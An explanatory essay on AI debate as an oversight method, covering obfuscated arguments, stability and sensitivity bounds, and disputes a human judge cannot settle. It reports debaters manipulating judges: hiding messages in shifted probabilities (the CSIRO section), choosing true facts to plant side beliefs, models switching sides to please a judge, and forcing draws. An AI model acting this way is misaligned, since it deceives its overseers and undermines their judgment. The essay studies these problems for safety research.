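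This removes the advantage of Alice's 1,000 ranges. Bob says that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks one at random and says that his figure is too low, she earns 0.001 the 999 times out of 1,000 that she is right and loses 0.999 the one time she is wrong, so on average she earns nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is, so the burden of finding the error has moved from Bob to her.

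The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob can produce figures that she can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. This takes a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, but the bound on that multiple contains the term 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That term is about a billion with ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ with 99, so the guarantee is only useful when Alice breaks each claim into a few parts.

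An honest Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob. Suppose she has a sound proof with 1,000 steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which, which would give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Each figure is off by only 0.001, so Alice gains almost nothing by disputing it, even though Bob's overall claim implies that her proof fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable breakdown for an honest Alice to win. A breakdown is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The proof with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, while a conclusion with plenty of independent support might have ρ = 2 or 3. Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question in her own breakdown. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round, so that Alice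 gains more when she finally catches Bob than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. If her breakdowns are unstable, Bob can still beat her false claims, but she may also lose when her claims are true. In code review, she might make her case more stable by supplying many tests, so that the conclusion would hold despite doubts about any one of them.

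The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one sub-claim given the others), while the corrected version of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's probability separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and later wrote the October 2026 protocol with Brown-Cohen.

Even when everything is stable, the guarantee has two limits. It is an average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular one can still be wrong. It also requires Alice to commit to a strategy before Bob finds the best response to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. To approximate this in training, the developers would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case relies on this protocol, still list the absence of obfuscated arguments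 among their key assumptions.

### Letting Bob object to a sensitive breakdown

Li and colleagues removed both limits in October 2026 with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It begins with agreement on the one-step aggregator, which is the rule for combining the sub-claims (such as "a majority must be true"), and on a limit to how sensitive a breakdown may be.

In each round, Alice breaks her current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to the claim she is defending, or she loses immediately. Bob then measures how sensitive her breakdown is. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, he wins the debate. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities explained below, and it becomes the subject of the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the final claim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

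The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same number ρ as in the stability condition. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse her conclusion if someone reversed all of them at once. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B). Then

ρ = max Σ w(B), summed over all sensitive blocks,

subject to w(B) ≥ 0 for every block and, for each sub-claim, Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain it.

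This total is large when a few errors are enough to overturn the conclusion and they could be in many different places. It is small when only a large set of errors would overturn the conclusion, because the blocks then overlap heavily.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that always comes with a twin, called its dual, that has the same answer. The dual tells Bob how to choose. He gives each sub-claim i a weight t(i), and

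ρ = min Σ t(i), summed over all sub-claims,

subject to t(i) ≥ 0 for every sub-claim and Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive block.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ. The weights t(i) in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, so he picks a sub-claim from any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If she says that 66 of them do, at least 17 of the 66 must fail before she loses her majority of 50. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she instead says that two-thirds of a large number of papers do, at least a sixth of all the papers must fail before she loses her majority. That is a quarter of the supporting papers, so if she is wrong about the majority, a supporting paper picked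 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of being bad, and ρ = 4.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper among them reverses the conclusion. Each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ = 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Likewise, ρ = n when a claim is true only if all n of its sub-claims are true. The table applies the formula to several cases, and its last column gives ρ⁵, the scale of the search when the debate has five layers of the same kind.

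| What Alice claims | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 50 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 66 of 99 support her | 17 | 3.9 | 882 |
| 55 of 99 support her | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 50 of 99 support her | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and she needs every one | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

Bob doesn't need to know anything about where the error is, so Alice gains nothing by hiding it. Her 1,000 ranges have ρ = 1,000, so if the limit on ρ is 4, Bob wins as soon as she presents them.

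An honest Alice with a real prime number can still win, because she needs only one breakdown that is robust enough. The Miller–Rabin test, a quick test for primes, tries a number against many values. A prime passes with all of them, but an odd composite number fails with at least three-quarters of them. Alice can therefore claim that her number passes with every value, using the rule that a number is prime if it passes with more than half. Here ρ is about 2, and if she is lying, one random value exposes her at least three-quarters of the time.

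### The chance of catching a lie

If Alice's main claim is false, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false as well, since the agreed rule would otherwise have led to the truth. Correcting all the false answers at once would reverse her conclusion. The false answers are therefore a sensitive block, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice has to defend a false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that the judge is looking at a false final claim, or that Alice has already lost, is at least

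(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the worst-case chance of catching a liar in a single debate is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The liar then survives 99.9% of the time, which is no better than with the 1,000 ranges. Repeating the debate improves the odds. After 1,024 independent debates on the same answer, the chance of having caught a lie at least once is 63%, and it reaches 95% after about 3,070 debates and 99% after about 4,700. If the judge gets every final claim right, an honest Alice with a robust breakdown never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

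If every claim has 99 sub-claims, a tree with five layers of sub-claims contains 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human ruling for this tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims. With the new protocol, Alice and Bob deal with 495 sub-claims per debate, or about 1.5 million over 3,070 debates, and the judge makes up to 3,070 rulings. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a human ruling costs. The new protocol would be practical for an important research result, but probably not for every answer in a training run unless a model replaced the human judge.

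A developer can discourage lying in training without catching every lie, as long as lying loses reward on average. But if Alice gains 1 from each lie that survives and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 1,023. Such rare and extreme penalties would make training slow and erratic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a related point about their 2025 protocol, in which developers might have to run on the order of ρᵈ debates before seeing a useful training signal.

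The guarantee is much stronger than the 2025 protocol's. It holds for each question separately, and Bob can use the same method whatever Alice does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, so neither debater has to anticipate the other's play. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also no longer needs computing power that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims.

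The drawback is that Bob doesn't use what he knows. Solving a linear program and drawing at random takes no understanding of social science, so his role is closer to an auditor's than a debater's. A capable Bob with a good hunch about where Alice went wrong might do much better than chance, but the theorem does not account for this.

### Claims that depend on every step

Every step in a mathematical proof has to hold, so a proof with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000. The same is true of a simulation with 1,000 steps. The halving method used to count primes has this problem too, because both halves of the count must be right, so ρ = 2 even with only two sub-claims. If Bob has to guess which half is wrong, this factor of 2 compounds over 20 rounds to 2²⁰, or about a million, which is as many as there were numbers to check.

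Contracts and software seem similar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues opened their 2023 paper with an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. A contract may be sound only if every clause is. Even the example with the 99 papers is less robust than it looks, because the limit on ρ applies in every round. A majority of papers gives a ρ of about 4 at the top, but whether one of those papers is correct might depend on every step of its analysis.

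Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims divide into precise chains of reasoning and conclusions from noisy evidence. The debaters could then supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. This seems sensible for mathematics, but it helps less with an argument that combines many informal judgments and depends on all of them.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for such arguments, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many vague judgments all being right. If an argument needs 50 independent steps and a person is 99% sure of each, the conclusion has only about a 61% chance of being right. But Barnes and Christiano believed that for many important decisions no short or robust argument exists. These views are compatible, because a judge can be right to distrust a sensitive argument even when its conclusion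 is true and nobody has a better one.

### What a better protocol could still change

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree, can question Alice freely and can look up human answers to final claims one at a time. If the breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every point, a checker who is to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether Alice's claim is true or false, must look up at least

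(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

answers. For ρ = 4, five layers and a 5% risk of error, this comes to 922. The protocol needs about 3,070 debates to catch a lie with 95% probability, so it is within a factor of about three and a half of the minimum.

The proof starts with a tree in which Alice's claim is true and a checker who looks up m answers. Wherever the checker tends to look, there is a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion if flipped, and the checker has probability at most m/ρᵈ of seeing any of them. Flipping them gives a second tree in which Alice's claim is false. Unless m is large, the checker will usually see the same answers in both trees and so can't give the right verdict in both.

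Questioning Alice more cleverly or choosing better branches to follow therefore can't solve the problem of a sensitive tree. This is consistent with the single human ruling in doubly-efficient debate, because the count includes Bob's own predictions of what the judge would say.

The bound assumes that the only way to learn a human answer is to ask for it, and that the final claims are all different. If the answers followed a known pattern, a checker might infer many of them from a few. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, uses such patterns in a method with one AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, the method works when the answers have a simple algebraic structure, or when the result would stay the same even if a small share of them were wrong. It requires the full computation to be laid out at the start, whereas the October protocol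 lets Alice break claims down as the debate proceeds.

Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could write down human judgment as a formula, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment might help. They also raise the possibility of using Bob's abilities, since he can solve the same problems as Alice, whose computing power is also limited. No published protocol yet does this for sensitive arguments.

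### Honest answers with a hidden purpose

All these protocols are designed to produce the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026 by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is about how a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs without affecting the verdict. Suppose Alice rightly argues that a bridge is unsafe, and Bob argues that it is safe. Alice can win with any of several true arguments. If she also wants the judge to believe that the owner neglected maintenance, she can choose the evidence that hints at this. Bob has no false claim to attack, and the judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe.

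The CSIRO researchers work this out for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. Bob can successfully challenge a probability only if it is far enough from the truth, so Alice can shift her figures slightly. She might raise them all to signal one hidden message and lower them all to signal another. If the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning barely changes. But the information the transcript carries about the message grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until there is enough to reveal it.

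This channel appears to be slow. When K is 1, the safe shift is about 1/2,400, so Alice would need on the order of six million rounds to get most of a yes-or-no message across. The result also measures only what an observer could work out from the transcript, and a human judge might never notice the message. A debater who chooses among true arguments in plain language has far more freedom, so the bridge is a more realistic concern than the shifted probabilities.

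As a partial remedy, the researchers also let Bob object when Alice's stated probabilities have leaned in the same direction over a recent stretch of rounds. An honest debater defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater who keeps making detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. Longer stretches expose smaller shifts, but the judge has to examine every round in the stretch. Under the published formula, the check can detect the shifts Alice could previously make safely only if it covers more than 256 rounds. It also detects only persistent shifts in probabilities, so Alice could still choose which true facts about the bridge to mention.

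## Which disputes never reach a claim a person can judge?

Narrowing is supposed to end at a small claim that the judge can check. Some disputes contain no such claim, however hard the debaters look for one. Many of them are status-quo disputes, which are disputes over how things now stand or over whether to keep an existing arrangement. (This is a plain description, not an established term.)

Suppose a hospital's emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year, and a nurse triages each one, assigning one of five levels of urgency. The hospital could buy software to do this instead. Alice argues that the hospital should keep nurse triage, and Bob argues that it should switch to the software.

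Everything Alice says about the nurses and everything Bob says about the software may be true, and they may still disagree about which conclusion those facts support. If Alice's case were a proof, Bob could look for its first wrong line, but her case may not contain a false statement for him to find. They are also comparing a system that has years of records with one that this hospital has never used.

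### Four kinds of claim

The overall dispute depends on claims of several kinds, and some narrow much better than others.

| Claim | Kind | What the debaters can narrow it to | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients waited 47 minutes on average last year | Countable fact | One patient's record | Nothing, if the record is accurate |
| The nurses' sorting causes the long waits | Causal claim | Whether a particular comparison was fair | What would have happened otherwise |
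| The software would save two lives a year | Forecast | Results at other hospitals | Whether this hospital would see the same results |
| Saving those lives is worth longer waits for other patients | Value | The size of the trade-off | Whether to accept it |

**Disputes about countable facts** are easy to narrow. If the debaters keep halving the year's patients, as they did with the primes, they reach a single record in 16 steps. Irving and colleagues point out that this takes work even for a statistic as simple as an average. The debaters have to compute the average for every group they split off, and the judge has to understand what the groups are. Groups based on arrival date are easier to understand than a group like "patients who resembled this one."

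**Causal claims** are harder because nobody can send the same patients through both systems. If the hospital had randomly assigned some days to nurses and others to software, the debaters could narrow most of the dispute to counts of what happened on each kind of day. Without such a trial, they might narrow it to whether staffing was the same in the two months Bob compares, but the judge would still have to estimate how the patients would have fared under the other system.

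People can also disagree about causes when they agree on all the facts. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people. In one, a father named Joe stops to help an injured person on his way to pick up his son from school. A neighbour gets tired of waiting and drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car and injures the boy. Did Joe cause the injury? More information about the accident wouldn't help answer that. For the causal questions they kept, no more than 70% of the people asked had given the same answer.

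**Forecasts** depend on outcomes the judge can't see before giving a verdict. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never gets to see it. The hospital will learn how the software performs there only if it switches from the nurses to the software, and then only long after the verdict. The debaters can still narrow the forecast to checkable facts about other hospitals, but then they have to argue about how similar those hospitals are to this one.

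Questions of **value** remain even when everything else is settled. Suppose the debaters agree that the software would save two lives a year and add five minutes to 50,000 other visits. The judge then has to weigh two lives against about 4,200 hours of waiting. Narrowing the dispute has helped, because this question is short and easy to understand. The judge can decide it but has nothing to check the decision against.

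### When the dispute is about how the evidence adds up

Suppose Bob cites three studies of the software at other hospitals. Each study's result is three times as likely if the software is better than nurses as it would be if it isn't, so each favours his view by 3 to 1. The judge starts at even odds. If the studies are independent, the judge should multiply:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27,

which gives odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If all three studies analyse the same data in much the same way, the second and third add nothing. The odds are then 3 to 1, or 75%.

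Now suppose Alice shows that the analysis in one or more of the studies is so flawed that they should count for nothing.

| Studies Alice refutes | Probability if the studies are independent | Probability if they share the same data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 75% |
| One | 90% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 75% |
| All three | 50% | 50% |

If the hospital must be at least 85% sure before it switches, refuting one study never changes its decision, but showing that all three rest on the same data does, even if each study is sound. Alice's best argument is therefore about how the studies combine, and no single study contains the error.

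This fits badly with the convention that a debater loses if one of its arguments has a flaw. Under that convention, Alice could win by refuting one study even if the evidence still favoured Bob by 9 to 1. Irving and colleagues propose having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstates it. If Bob has said that each study favours him by only 3 to 1, Alice gains nothing by showing that one is weak.

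Confidence levels prevent an unfair win but don't settle the dispute. Bob's three figures are right whether the final probability is 96% or 75%. Irving and colleagues say such debates would need testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

They also suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence, and that the other be able to challenge the summary at any point until the debaters reach a single consideration. They expect this to work perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but are unsure about other cases. Independent studies combine by addition if the judge uses logarithms. Each of the three studies adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58, for a total of about 4.75. Alice can dispute one part of this total just as she could dispute half of a count of primes.

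If the studies overlap, their evidence can't simply be added together, and Alice has to challenge the addition itself. Sometimes she can narrow this dispute too. If two papers list the same hospitals and dates, the judge can compare the lists. But suppose the studies used different patients, and all the hospitals had volunteered to try the software. Hospitals that volunteer may be unusually well run, so the studies could share a bias without sharing any data. The right probability might then be anywhere from 75% to 96%, or even lower, and there is no record the judge can check to find out.

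The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this dispute by assuming that everyone agrees at the start on how the sub-claims combine. The majority vote in their example would count three papers on the same patients as three votes. The debaters could agree on a better rule, but if the rule is what they disagree about, the protocol can't begin. (Even with an agreed rule, a sensitive decomposition would lose Alice the debate.)

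One way forward is to agree on a method before anyone looks at the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of caffeine research, where the researcher first writes a plan. It specifies which studies to include (only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks) and which statistical model will combine them. The debaters can then argue about whether a single study has a clear flaw. In a second version, the AI system proposes the plan and justifies each part, so the debaters can argue about the plan as well.

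The hospital could do the same, and include a rule that studies of the same patients count once. This seems the best available answer to the aggregation problem, but it works only as far as people can agree on what a good method is. They often can for evidence from clinical trials, but they would find it much harder to agree on a formula for combining two trials, a series of complaints and the opinion of an experienced nurse.

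### Concepts the judge does not have

A judge can sometimes rule on a claim without understanding it. In the category theory example, the judge only had to see that one statement contradicted three others. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when people can apply a concept mechanically, because the judge can then check that the debaters followed the procedure. But they note that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. For example, a triage nurse may notice that a patient "looks ill" and be right most of the time without being able to say why.

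Even familiar words can be ambiguous. In the physics trials at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's whole weight. "Weight" could mean the downward force or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the air also holds the iceberg up a little. The phrase could even include the air that the iceberg displaces. Whether a statement was true could depend on which meaning was chosen. Narrowing a debate to a small piece of an argument makes the problem worse because it removes the context that made the terms clear. The researchers expected ambiguity to be a much bigger problem with less familiar concepts.

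Sometimes a dispute depends on a method of reasoning the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who doesn't understand probability and so can't tell whether someone has combined the evidence correctly. More advanced arguments might depend on methods that no human knows yet. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, which might be impossible.

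In other cases, even the debaters have no explanation. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about the surprising behaviour of slinkies because videos clearly showed what happened but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They did not expect debate to work when a debater could only say that the evidence showed a claim was true. This may be a serious restriction. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. For example, triage software trained on millions of records might correctly identify a certain mix of symptoms as dangerous without having any argument that a doctor could follow.

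The debaters could still narrow a dispute about how well the software has worked. Bob might claim that 80 of the last 1,000 patients with those symptoms became seriously ill within a day, and the judge could check this in the records. That would be good evidence for relying on the warning with similar patients, but little evidence about whether it would still be reliable after a new disease arrived or the hospital changed its treatments. An explanation would be most useful in those cases.

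### When every step is plausible but the whole is not

Alice might forecast the software's effect by simulating a winter in the department, with patients arriving at random. She could choose events that are each plausible but very unlikely to all happen, as with the 100 coin tosses that all came up heads, and Bob would have no false step to point to.

He may be able to point to a suspicious pattern. If Alice's winter has 90 quieter-than-usual days in a row, and each day had an even chance of being quiet, the odds against this are about 10²⁷ to 1. But Alice could choose more carefully, keeping the number of patients normal every day and having the sickest ones always arrive just after a bed becomes free. Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always some measure that exposes this kind of manipulation.

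Bob could also simulate a second winter, just as plausible as Alice's, in which the department is overwhelmed. This would suggest that a single simulation can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a typical simulation by finding a very unusual winter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, in which Alice states only probabilities, is a partial answer because neither debater chooses the random events. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that the next patient comes by ambulance. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the protocol adds them to get 1.33 and keeps only the fractional part, 0.33. Since this is below 0.40, the patient comes by ambulance. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one copy answers at random.

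A busy emergency department may not meet the protocol's condition that small errors in the probabilities must not add up to a very different answer. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, if staff can treat m patients an hour and a patients arrive, the average patient spends

1/(m − a)

hours in the department. With m = 8 and a = 7, this is one hour. If a is really 7.5, it is two hours. An error of half a patient an hour doubles the answer, and an error that small could easily go unchallenged. The method is more promising for systems with spare capacity, where the same error would hardly matter.

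### Debates too long to hold in mind

A judge might be able to check every step of a debate but still lose track of the whole. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. They argue that this may be enough, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go between experts without understanding the strategy, by checking that each move follows the rules and counting the final score. In theory, a judge who sees only a sliding window of statements can still settle any question in PSPACE, provided the statements are not too long.

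The Go judge manages this because the board always shows everything that matters about the earlier moves. Counting primes works similarly, because each step begins with the one figure that Alice is now defending. In the triage dispute, though, statement 80 might depend on a definition of "urgent" that the debaters agreed on in statement 12, which the judge can no longer see. Barnes and colleagues let debaters refer back to earlier text and guaranteed to the judge that the references were accurate. That helps with definitions, but it would help less if the judge had to weigh ten considerations against each other, unless the debaters kept a running total that the judge could trust.

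Irving and colleagues also concede that judging through a window feels unnatural and may lead to more mistakes. A debate of 100 statements has 98 windows of three consecutive statements. If a judge checks them all and has an independent 1% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The debaters can reduce this risk by directing the judge to the window that matters, but only if one window is enough to decide the dispute.

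### Questions of value

A dispute can be controversial without being about values. Many people had strong opinions on the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, but the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure accuracy. They would have no right answer to measure against for a question about values, such as whether to accept longer waits to save two lives.

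Two experiments from 2025 tested debate on questions of this kind, both with AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models for their views on each question five times, then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

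Because there were no right answers, Carro and colleagues measured how often each debater won, and they counted a debater as lying when it defended a position it had rejected beforehand. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another of their results makes me-too agreement a plausible explanation.

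The debaters may have won with their own views because the judge already shared them. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, about 85% of the verdicts on a typical question went to the same side, whoever was defending it. Random verdicts would give about 58%. The models had probably learned from similar text and human feedback, so the debater and the judge would often have shared a view. It's also possible that one side of many questions had the better arguments. Without right answers, the experiment can't show whether the judge was biased or judging well.

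The debaters also adapted to what they thought the judge believed. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice, and let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. When debaters took turns, speaking second was a clear advantage in five of the six pairings.

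Radharapu and colleagues tested whether AI judges can recognise that a question has no agreed answer. They used about 900 questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, political controversies and unsolved scientific questions such as whether parallel universes exist. Five models answered the questions directly and could stay neutral. They also judged three-round debates, in which they could declare a tie.

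The models were usually much less neutral when judging debates than when answering questions themselves. On the unsolved questions, GPT-4o's share of neutral verdicts was 52 percentage points lower than its share of neutral answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 85 points lower. How often a debate ended in a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates, whichever model was debating, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62–65%. These models are old by now, but the result suggests that a clear verdict isn't a reliable sign that the question had a clear answer.

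On political questions, the judges tended to rely on historical constitutional precedent, and on scientific questions with mixed evidence, they tended to answer "no". Radharapu and colleagues gave these as examples and did not measure how common they were. A judge with the same habits might favour the hospital's present system simply because it is already there.

It is not obvious what would count as a correct verdict on such questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes one candidate, the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it directly, and the paper predicts that people and cultures would still disagree after reaching it.

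What is correct may also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In some communities, it may be right to return at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much one *should* return, but not by asking how much people usually return. Likewise, if the hospital has a published policy on how to rank patients, the debaters can narrow part of their dispute to what the policy says. This wouldn't help if Bob objects that the policy itself is wrong.

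A third approach is to test for answers that are clearly unacceptable. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical applicants got different response rates depending on whether their names sounded White or African American. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, even if they don't know which applicants an employer should interview. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests checking whether a few steps of debate reduce this bias. Researchers could test triage similarly by changing only the patients' names and seeing whether the verdict changes. Passing the test wouldn't settle how many hours of waiting a life is worth, but failing it would show that something had gone wrong in the debate.

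## What should the verdict be when the judge does not settle?

The triage debate could easily end with the judge still undecided, perhaps because the studies came from hospitals unlike this one. The debaters still need a reward, and the hospital needs to know what to do. A default verdict is the outcome the rules impose in such cases. Debaters who know the default will adapt their strategy to it. The 2018 proposal also lets a debater argue that the question can't be settled, and win on that basis.

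### Proving that nobody can tell

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer every question. The debaters may not know the answer, or the debate may need more time than anyone has. If the rules forced an answer, users could not tell the misleading answers from the true ones. The judge should therefore reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater also shows that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise a debater could win any debate by saying "I don't know."

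In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with any advantage of Alaska she could offer in response.

Suppose a debate is about who wins from a certain position in a board game, and it can last only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to decide the question. They then play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice has shown that 100 moves were too few. She doesn't have to describe every way the game might go, because Bob has every reason to look for the fastest win.

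Alice has to show that she can force a long game and that its outcome matters, not just that long games exist. Professional games of Go hardly ever last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. They illustrate what Alice has to show with two small game trees. In the version below, which fills in some of the numbers, Alice wants a high final number and Bob wants a low one. Bob claims that with best play the number is at most 4, and the debate allows only two moves, one by each player.

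| | If Alice goes left, Bob can choose | If Alice goes right, Bob can choose |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 4 or 7 | 2, or a third move in which Alice picks 5 or 3 |
| Second tree | 4 or 7 | 10, or a third move in which Alice picks 5 or 3 |

In the first tree, Bob can prove in two moves that the value is at most 4, since he takes the 4 if Alice goes left and the 2 if she goes right. He never needs the third move, so Alice can't justify a claim of ignorance. In the second tree, Alice goes right. Bob can then take the 10, which contradicts his claim, or give her a third move, which would come after the debate has ended. Either way, he can't show that the value is at most 4. The true value is 5, but Alice can't show that in two moves either, because Bob won't take the 10, so the correct answer is "We can't tell in two moves."

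This works perfectly only if both players make no mistakes. If Bob overlooks a win in 60 moves, Alice's claim of ignorance succeeds even though it is false. Arguments in words also have no final score. Suppose Alice says that the existing studies can't show whether the triage software would work at this hospital. Bob can answer with a trial from three similar hospitals, but someone has to decide whether those hospitals are similar enough, and that may be the question the judge couldn't settle.

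### How much should an admission of ignorance earn?

Irving and colleagues say judges need to strike a balance in how readily they accept a debater's claim of ignorance. If judges accept it too easily, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless. If they hardly ever accept it, a debater who doesn't know the answer does better to bluff. Developers would notice the first failure because the debaters would keep claiming ignorance, but they might miss the second, where one debater should have admitted ignorance but the other can't win by pointing that out.

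Planted questions would help with both. Researchers could take stories like those in the New York experiment and, for some questions, delete the passage containing the answer from everyone's copy. Claims of ignorance should succeed when the passage is missing and fail when it is left in. This would test only the kinds of ignorance that researchers know how to create.

Experiments on single models suggest how delicate the balance can be. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1 and "I don't know" earned r, which they varied. If a model has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when

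p > (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion parameters) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The first row makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that reward admitting ignorance never beats guessing. At the other end of the table, Granite stopped answering altogether, although it had been right on 46.8% of the questions before training. The same reward worked better for Qwen, whose wrong answers fell from 32.5% of the total to 10.3%, though its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the reward clearly affected the two models very differently.

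On open-ended mathematics problems, training Granite with the reward alone produced no abstentions. The model had almost never said "I don't know", so training had nothing to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues showed it examples of abstaining before applying the reward, it abstained on 44.4% of the problems with r at −0.5 and on 96.1% with r at 0. A debater that has never argued for ignorance may need similar examples before a reward for doing so has any effect.

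Developers can instead fix the reward for abstaining at 0 and vary the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 corresponds to 50% confidence and a penalty of 9 to 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the required confidence in the instructions, so that the model can answer only when its confidence is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold, and its own method trains a model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

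These models had no opponent. In a debate, Bob earns a reward for showing that the question can be settled after all, so the reward for justified ignorance could be higher without leading models to claim ignorance on every question. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Who gains from a stalemate?

A debater may also leave the judge undecided without arguing for ignorance. Barnes and colleagues list "forcing a draw" among the dishonest strategies that worried them. The debater drags out the debate or creates confusion until the judge gives up. Whether this helps the debater depends on the default verdict.

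Suppose Alice, who defends the hospital's present system, has a 30% chance of winning if the judge settles. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so she expects 0.3 and Bob expects 0.7. The table gives their rewards if the judge doesn't settle. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

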